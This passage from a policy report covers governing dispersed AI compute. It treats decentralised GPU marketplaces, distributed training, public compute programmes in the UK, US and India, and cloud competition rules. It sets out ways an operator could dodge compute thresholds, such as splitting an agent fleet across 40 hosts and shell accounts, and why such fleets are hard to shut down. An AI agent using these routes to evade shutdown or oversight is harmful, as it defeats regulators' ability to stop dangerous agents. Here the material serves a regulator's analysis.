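- five data centres, with 120 H100s each

An RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, so the whole network has about 26 million TPP. One customer, a company based in Shenzhen, runs agents on 800 H100s, 20 from each of 40 small firms. Another 400 customers share the remaining 1,200 GPUs.

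**An identity check per account** covers all 401 customers, however little they use. At $20 each, the checks would cost the website about $8,000. If hosts had to do their own checks, and each small customer used ten hosts in a year, the hosts would need about 4,040 checks, costing $81,000. The check identifies the Shenzhen company if it uses one account in its own name, but not if it sets up 40 shell companies that each look like an unremarkable customer.

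**The effect of a compute threshold per site** depends almost entirely on where the regulator sets it. At 12 million TPP, the figure in the November 2026 export rule, it covers no hosts, because even the data centres have only 1.9 million TPP each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses a much stricter proposal to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This would cover all 45 firms and all five data centres, which make up only a sixth of the hosts but have 90% of the computing power. The regulator would then know where those GPUs are, but each of the 40 firms would still see only a customer with 20 of them.

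**A threshold on linked sites** applies to the total compute that several hosts supply to one customer. The Shenzhen company's 800 H100s total 12.6 million TPP, just above the limit in the export rule. If the sites count as linked, all 40 firms could need a licence, even though each supplies less than 3% of the threshold.

The sites in a marketplace where each firm rents out its own machines probably don't count as linked, because they don't work as a single system. They might if the network's software automatically moved jobs between hosts, and this could link all 300 hosts, including those with two gaming cards.

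The firms would also have to know about each other's rentals. On a network like Akash, they could use the public blockchain to add up an account's leases, but they could not see that its owner is in Shenzhen or has 39 other accounts.

| Rule | Hosts it reaches | Customers it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check per account | None, unless hosts do the checking | All 401 | Shell companies; what the agents do |
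| 12,000,000 TPP per site | None | None | The whole network |
| 16 H100s per site | 50, with 1,500 GPUs | None directly | One customer using many sites |
| 12,000,000 TPP across linked sites | 40, if their sites count as linked | The Shenzhen company | Separate accounts; unlinked sites |

The linked-site rule works only if someone can identify the customer and see all of that customer's rentals. The website is best placed to do both, so it would make sense for the website to keep a running total for each verified customer and tell hosts when a new order would exceed the limit. Individual hosts, especially those at home, should not have to calculate these totals themselves.

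### Training over slow connections

Site thresholds are based on the assumption that training a large model requires a large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this assumption could fail: "distributed" training, where one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" training, where many people contribute compute without central coordination. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates distributed training with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. A regulator would have little trouble finding the company behind such a project, but may have nobody to contact when training is decentralised.

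In conventional training, each machine holds a copy of the model, learns from different text and exchanges results with the others after every step. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. With low-communication methods, each machine takes dozens or hundreds of steps between exchanges and compresses what it sends. A developer can also split the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers. The machines then exchange intermediate results, which Agora compresses about a hundredfold.

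In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest collaborative training run over the internet and compare it with INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run. Agora's main test was a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained in May and June 2026, mostly on consumer GPUs.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
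| Training text | 1 trillion text tokens | 1.1 trillion text tokens | 500 billion text tokens |
| Hardware per participant | Eight H100s | At least eight B200s | One GPU, usually a consumer model |
| Participants | Up to 14 at once | Up to 20 at once; at least 70 in total | About 60 at once; 330 machines in total |
| Efficiency | GPUs computing 82% of the time | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time | 63% as much text per unit of GPU capacity as an H100 cluster |

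The efficiency figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B measure different things. Covenant-72B's GPUs spent little time waiting for data, but keeping GPUs busy doesn't guarantee efficient training. Copies of a model that are trained separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what they have learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of machines to eight is like losing a third of the compute. It also estimates, by a long extrapolation, that a developer using 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute for the same result.

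The finished model, Covenant-72B, still performed respectably, scoring 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Matching a model from 2023 is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that the method can compete with today's best models.

Anyone could apply to join either of the 2026 runs, but both depended on central services. Covenant-72B used a validator to choose whose contributions to include, Cloudflare to store them and the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate participants. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run was not decentralised. Pluralis controlled admission, and only its machines averaged the results. It reserved the first and last parts of the model for its own GPUs, which made up 30% of total computing capacity.

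A regulator could have stopped the Pluralis run by ordering the company to stop renewing credentials. Removing individual participants would have been much less effective. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and when many left at once, training recovered within a few thousand steps.

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication methods also make it easier to split a training run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Rahman's simulations suggest that training below the proposed site thresholds is feasible but costs more, though the exact costs are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models. Rahman recommends chip registries, inspections, whistleblower protection, and limits on memory as well as speed. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training doesn't reduce the total compute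 a developer needs, so controls on chip supply still matter.

### Why agents are easier to divide among hosts

Agents can usually run on separate hosts without any of these techniques. Training has to combine updates from every machine into one model, but one agent's work doesn't depend on another's unless the operator designs it that way. Each of the 40 firms can load its own copy of an open-weight model and serve its own share of agents. On the earlier estimates, the firms' 800 H100s could run between 2,000 and 16,000 agents.

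This makes a fleet hard to stop through hosts alone. If each of the 40 firms has a 90% chance of obeying a shutdown order within an hour, the chance that all of them do is only 1.5%. On average, four firms would still be running their machines, with enough GPUs for 200 to 1,600 agents. The operator could also replace lost machines through the website unless the website blocked the operator's account. An order should therefore go to the website and the hosts at the same time.

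The advantage disappears when a model is too large for one host, because the network delays every text token. Toth and Oprisa found that an ordinary language model split across three hosts wrote only about 2.8 text tokens a second. If an agent writes 500 text tokens in each round, the writing in a 50-round task would take about two and a half hours, compared with about eight minutes at the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier. Their own design avoids most of the delay by producing a whole passage in one pass, but for large models they tested only its speed.

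Many agents can share a split model, so its total output may be acceptable even if each agent runs slowly. This arrangement might suit overnight document processing, but not an agent that has to respond to a customer. A developer that wants to keep its model's parameters private is also unlikely to put them on strangers' machines.

Splitting a model also complicates the law. *Beyond Training* points out that rules tied to one jurisdiction are less effective when each machine performs only part of the inference. If the three hosts are in Norway, Brazil and Japan, no one country contains the whole model. But splitting also makes the agent easier to stop, because any one of the hosts can interrupt it, at least until the operator finds a replacement. If 40 hosts had complete copies, all of them would have to act.

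### Whether scattered compute defeats governance

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the political scientist Milton Mueller as the strongest sceptic. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. Kryś and colleagues worry more narrowly that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run models with no obvious point of intervention.

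Neither of the 2026 training runs was such a network. Each Covenant-72B participant ran eight B200s, which would cost about $29,000 a month to rent at an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour, so the participants were not hard-to-find hobbyists. Eight B200s have more computing power than 16 H100s, so the strict registration proposal would have covered every participant. It would also have covered Pluralis, but not most of the contributors to Pluralis-8B.

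Mueller's argument is stronger for agents. Someone with one gaming GPU can run a small model without joining any network, and no duty on websites or hosts will change that. For larger fleets, governance can be useful without total control. In the 2,000-GPU network, rules that covered one website and 50 hosts would apply to 90% of the computing power.

Decentralised networks still seem too small to matter for training frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, according to Rahman, which is about 5% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training Pluralis-8B took 0.3% of that threshold.

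This could change as decentralised training grows. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these networks can gather enough GPUs to do so this decade. Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest earlier runs in Epoch AI's estimate, so there is little sign yet of 20-fold growth in 2026.

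A network's small size is less reassuring when the concern is agents rather than frontier training. The 1,500 H100s in the imaginary network are less than 0.01% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, but they could run 3,750 to 30,000 agents. A few dozen agents could do serious damage by attacking computer networks. Regulators can reasonably exempt small networks from rules on frontier training, but not from the duty to cut off a dangerous agent.

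Supporters of decentralisation also argue that it protects people from arbitrary exclusion. Kryś and colleagues list reducing the concentration of power among its possible benefits, along with training on private data without it leaving its owner. The 18-day loss of Fable 5 in June showed that customers can lose a hosted model through no fault of their own.

A decentralised network does protect small customers from hosts that refuse to serve them. If nine-tenths of the 50 hosts with H100s refused a customer, the other five could still supply the two GPUs needed for a modest model. They could not supply 800 GPUs, so an operator that needed that many would still depend on most of the network. An open network can also exclude people for ordinary reasons. Of the 612 would-be contributors to Pluralis-8B, 404 were not admitted, mainly because Pluralis limited the number of machines.

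Requiring every host to demand a credential would weaken this protection, because the website that issues the credential could exclude a customer from the entire network. The law could reduce that risk by letting several independent bodies issue credentials, limiting the grounds for refusal, and giving customers a right of appeal. Hosts could also accept very small rentals without a credential, but they would then need a way to stop one customer from using hundreds of accounts.

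## Widening access to GPU capacity

Small customers may be unable to run agents even if every provider would accept them, because they can't afford the rent or larger customers have already reserved the GPUs. To change this, a government can buy compute and share it out, subsidise rentals, use competition law to get better terms from large providers, or limit how much inference large companies run. While chips are scarce, these measures mostly change who gets GPUs and do little to increase the supply.

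### Public compute in three countries

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers and companies time on publicly funded supercomputers. In June 2026, the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* listed 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, at Bristol, and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn, at Cambridge. A more recent page, *AI Research Resource*, lists Zenith, also at Cambridge, instead of Dawn.

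The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is still moving from a pilot to a permanent service. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, says NAIRR matches researchers with compute from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. One partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, gave a million hours on H100 GPUs, equivalent to running 114 of them continuously for a year.

The IndiaAI Mission owns few of the GPUs it offers. Private companies bid to supply them through a government portal, and the government pays part of each approved customer's bill.

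| | UK AI Research Resource | US NAIRR pilot | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 5,448 at Bristol, plus the Cambridge machine | No single total, because partners contribute time | More than 38,000 on offer |
| Price to users | Free, but companies must fund part of the project | Free | About ₹65 per GPU-hour |
| Main users | Researchers and smaller companies | Researchers and educators | Researchers, students, start-ups, small firms and government bodies |
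| Wait | Up to two months on the small-company route | Up to three months, then one to three weeks to set up | Automatic approval below 5,000 GPU-hours; about two to six weeks above |
| Reported use | About 850 current projects and 3,800 users on Isambard-AI | More than 800 projects since January 2024 | 237 projects approved by August 2026 |

The Indian price is probably an average across many kinds of chip. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour, or ₹153 each. After the standard 40% subsidy, the customer pays ₹92 for each H100, or about $1.02 at an illustrative ₹90 to the dollar. The neocloud average is $2.74.

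India has the most GPUs of the three programmes but has struggled to get them used. In February, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported that customers were using only 15,114 of about 40,000, and suggested that bureaucracy might be the cause. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours by August, enough to run 38,000 GPUs for ten days. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 15,114 GPUs would use up 9.3 million hours in less than a month. The August figure may leave out large allocations for training national models, or the February figure may include GPUs that customers had reserved but weren't running.

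In October, an official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) said that demand in India was too low and that suppliers should be able to sell GPU time worldwide. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips. Both can be true if the portal's GPUs are the wrong type or its terms don't suit the work. A consultant quoted in Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) complains of a seven-day limit on leases, which would also inconvenience anyone running agents continuously.

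The Indian government plans to buy five years of time on its next 10,000 GPUs in advance and hand it out as people apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average price of ₹115, it would spend about ₹50 billion, nearly half of the mission's total budget. This would guarantee suppliers an income but leave taxpayers paying for idle GPUs.

There is better evidence of how many people use these programmes than of what they achieve. Published models from India's programme include two from Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The UK and US project counts don't show how much of the work would have happened without free compute.

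### Whether public GPUs can run agents

IndiaAI is the most open to agents. Its price guide recommends particular GPUs for agents and multi-agent systems. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that inference qualifies for the 40% subsidy and training a national foundation model for 100%.

The UK and US programmes are for research and early development. UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, limits its route for small companies to pre-launch work on products. A firm could therefore test 40 customer-service agents on Isambard-AI but would have to move them elsewhere before selling the service. American researchers who study agents may not need a GPU, because NAIRR also offers credit for hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*.

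Gilham (2026) reports in *Agentic Ops* that researchers on the Isambard-AI supercomputer rely heavily on agents to help them use the machine, which has created new problems for its staff. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Using AI agents* tells researchers not to give an agent their password or let it run commands they haven't reviewed. It also bans agents from the shared computers that everyone logs in through, because one agent can open many connections and leave programs running there.

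It is hard to enforce a distinction between research and commercial use of subsidised GPUs. In November, Sarvam drew criticism for offering Chinese open-weight models commercially after receiving subsidised GPUs. The government denied any misuse, and Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that Sarvam runs its commercial service on GPUs it bought with private investment. An auditor could check this from billing records if the subsidised and privately funded GPUs are separate, but not if one cluster is used for both research and commercial work.

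### Sharing out 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a government has 1,000 H100s to share for a year, and 300 applicants (180 university groups, 90 start-ups and 30 established companies) want ten each. The university groups could pay $1 per GPU-hour, the start-ups $2.50 and the companies $2.70, just under the market rent of $2.74. Suppose also that reviewers prefer applicants who have used GPUs before, and that their top 100 are 70 university groups, 15 start-ups and 15 companies.

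| Method | University groups | Start-ups | Established companies | Government income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, free to winners | 60 on average | 30 on average | 10 on average | None |
| Merit, free to winners | 70 | 15 | 15 | None |
| Auction | 0 | 70 | 30 | $21.9 million |

A free award is worth about $240,000 at market rent. Established companies could almost have afforded that rent themselves, so awards to them add little new work. A lottery gives newcomers the best chance, but companies can raise their odds by entering more than once. A company that entered through five subsidiaries would have about an 87% chance of winning at least once, compared with 33% for a single entry.

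Merit review should select better projects, but it takes time and favours people good at writing proposals. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research company FSID CORE, told Singh that first-come, first-served allocation has the same bias. He would give researchers in areas such as safety a basic allocation with few formalities, and give start-ups more as they show results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would instead concentrate GPUs on a few strong players, because frontier models benefit so much from scale.

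The auction excludes every university group, but its income of $21.9 million could be used to rent GPUs for them. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that would rent another 912 GPUs for a year, enough for 91 groups, if the market had that many to spare.

UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) allocates GPU time by merit and lottery. It offered 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. Applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, and UKRI uses the reviews to sort proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partly random draw decides among the middle tier until the hours run out. This is sensible when reviewers can identify weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones. The criteria include whether the work would be impossible without public compute, which should screen out companies that could rent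 GPUs. They also include previous use of GPUs, which works against newcomers, though they can apply for a smaller award first.

### Subsidising rentals

A subsidy lets customers use private clouds, so the state doesn't have to build or fill a data centre. The UK's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credit, with a ballot if too many qualified. At an illustrative $1.30 to the pound, £400,000 rents about 22 H100s for a year at the average neocloud price, but fewer than five at the highest hyperscaler price of $12.29 per GPU-hour. How much compute a company gets therefore depends as much on which sellers are approved as on the size of the grant.

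The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that customers could spend at any cloud that meets open technical standards. In return, customers would have to publish the models and datasets they produced. The vouchers would avoid India's approval delays, but the publication rule would deter companies that need to keep their models private. Vouchers also work poorly when GPUs are sold out, because extra spending raises rental prices before it brings in more GPUs.

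In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects to spending so much on compute. He argues that competition already makes AI cheaper every year, so public money would do more good paying for Indian-language datasets, which the market won't supply. This is persuasive for projects that can wait, but H100 rental prices rose during 2026, so a start-up that needs a GPU now can't count on falling prices.

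### Competition rules and fair terms

Competition authorities can try to improve the terms that customers get from existing providers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for 21 months. National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reports the CMA's findings that the two companies received up to 70% of UK customers' cloud spending and that technical and commercial barriers made switching difficult. For example, a customer may have to pay to move its data out or rewrite software that uses one provider's tools. The CMA also found that Microsoft's licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* explains that the licences encourage customers to run Windows Server on Microsoft's own cloud, and reports that Amazon and Microsoft both rejected the CMA's conclusions.

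In July 2025, the investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. This would let the CMA set rules for them on pricing, licensing and compatibility with other clouds. In March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for now. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is underusing its powers. The CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* says the commitments did not specifically address software licensing, which the CMA planned to cover in a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software.

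The EU has gone further on switching costs. From 12 January 2027, its Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the stricter duties that the Digital Markets Act places on "gatekeepers". It aimed to finish in about a year.

These remedies would help some agent operators much more than others. At an illustrative transfer fee of $0.09 per gigabyte, moving a 140-gigabyte open-weight model costs $12.60, and the operator could instead download a new copy elsewhere for free. A company whose agents search 500 terabytes of its own files would pay $45,000 to move them. Windows licences also matter less for GPU rental than for ordinary business computing, because AI servers mostly run Linux. Easier switching gives customers more bargaining power, but it doesn't add capacity when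 every provider has sold out.

### Tradable limits on inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market modelled on carbon trading. Each year, a regulator would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use on inference. Companies could sell or save spare allowances, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their limit. Bornstein and Bedi hope this would cut emissions and give small, efficient companies something to sell.

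In the model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computation. If it performs x operations at a cost of a each, it maximises −x<sup>−k</sup> − ax, where k measures how quickly extra operations improve performance. The best choice is x = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. When allowances can be traded, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so the cost per operation rises to a + b and the company computes less. If k and a are both 1 and b is 0.5, inference falls by 18%.

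This proof assumes that the company's allowance is fixed. But under the proposed allocation rule, the allowance depends on the company's own use:

allowance = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

A company that computes more therefore earns a larger allowance. If the adjustment factor is 1 and the allowance tracks current use, the cost of an operation is not a + b but a + b(1 − B/E), where B is the benchmark and E is the company's own power per operation. With the same numbers as before:

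| Company | Cost per operation | Change in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance, as in the proof | 1.5 | −18% |
| Uses 25% more power per operation than the benchmark | 1.1 | −5% |
| Matches the benchmark | 1.0 | None |
| Uses 20% less power per operation than the benchmark | 0.875 | +7% |

The scheme would reward efficient hardware but wouldn't reliably reduce computation. Bornstein and Bedi suggest averaging use over two years, as the EU does for carbon. Averaging would delay this effect but not remove it.

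The rule also fails to reward better software. A company that answered the same questions with half the operations would lose half its allowance. DeepSeek, the paper's main example of efficiency, saved money this way. Because only companies above a size threshold take part, universities and the smallest firms would have no allowances to sell. A regulator could fix some of these problems by basing allowances on useful output, though text tokens are a poor measure because companies with wordy models would receive more. It could also auction some allowances and spend the income on public compute.

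### Access and supervision

Measures that give customers more choice can make providers harder to supervise. Sastry and colleagues think concentration helps governance, whereas Bornstein and Bedi worry that a few companies could gain power over society that no government can check.

Having more sellers makes it easier for a refused customer to find GPU capacity elsewhere, whether the customer was refused because of a mistaken fraud alert or for running a fleet of criminal agents. Suppose each seller independently has a 90% chance of refusing a particular operator. With five sellers, the operator has a 41% chance of finding at least one that accepts. With 50, the chance is over 99%.

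Common rules can reduce this conflict, because a regulator can supervise 50 sellers that keep the same records more easily than five that keep none. Governments can use subsidies to introduce such rules without forcing them on the whole market. IndiaAI already requires users to log in with a government-backed digital identity, restricts access to approved network addresses and carries out regular audits. A voucher scheme could similarly pay only sellers that verify customers and have someone on call to receive shutdown orders. Sellers outside the scheme could still skip these measures, so the scheme would complement general duties on providers, not replace them.

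Fair-terms rules need a similar balance. A duty to serve every customer would stop a provider from cutting off a dangerous agent. A narrower duty to give reasons for a refusal and offer a quick appeal would help people refused by mistake, while letting the provider keep the account closed during the appeal.

Access programmes can also limit what providers learn about customers. The NAIRR committee that matches projects to GPUs includes representatives of every supplier, some of which may compete with the applicants. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) notes that researchers who ask only for government-funded resources can hide their proposals from the private partners.

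Public compute helps researchers who can't afford commercial GPUs, but it gives them little protection against the government cutting off their access. UKRI reserves the right to pause any project on the AI Research Resource for urgent national needs, and a ministry that wanted to exclude someone could reject their application. Customers worried about this need independent private sellers, preferably in more than one country.
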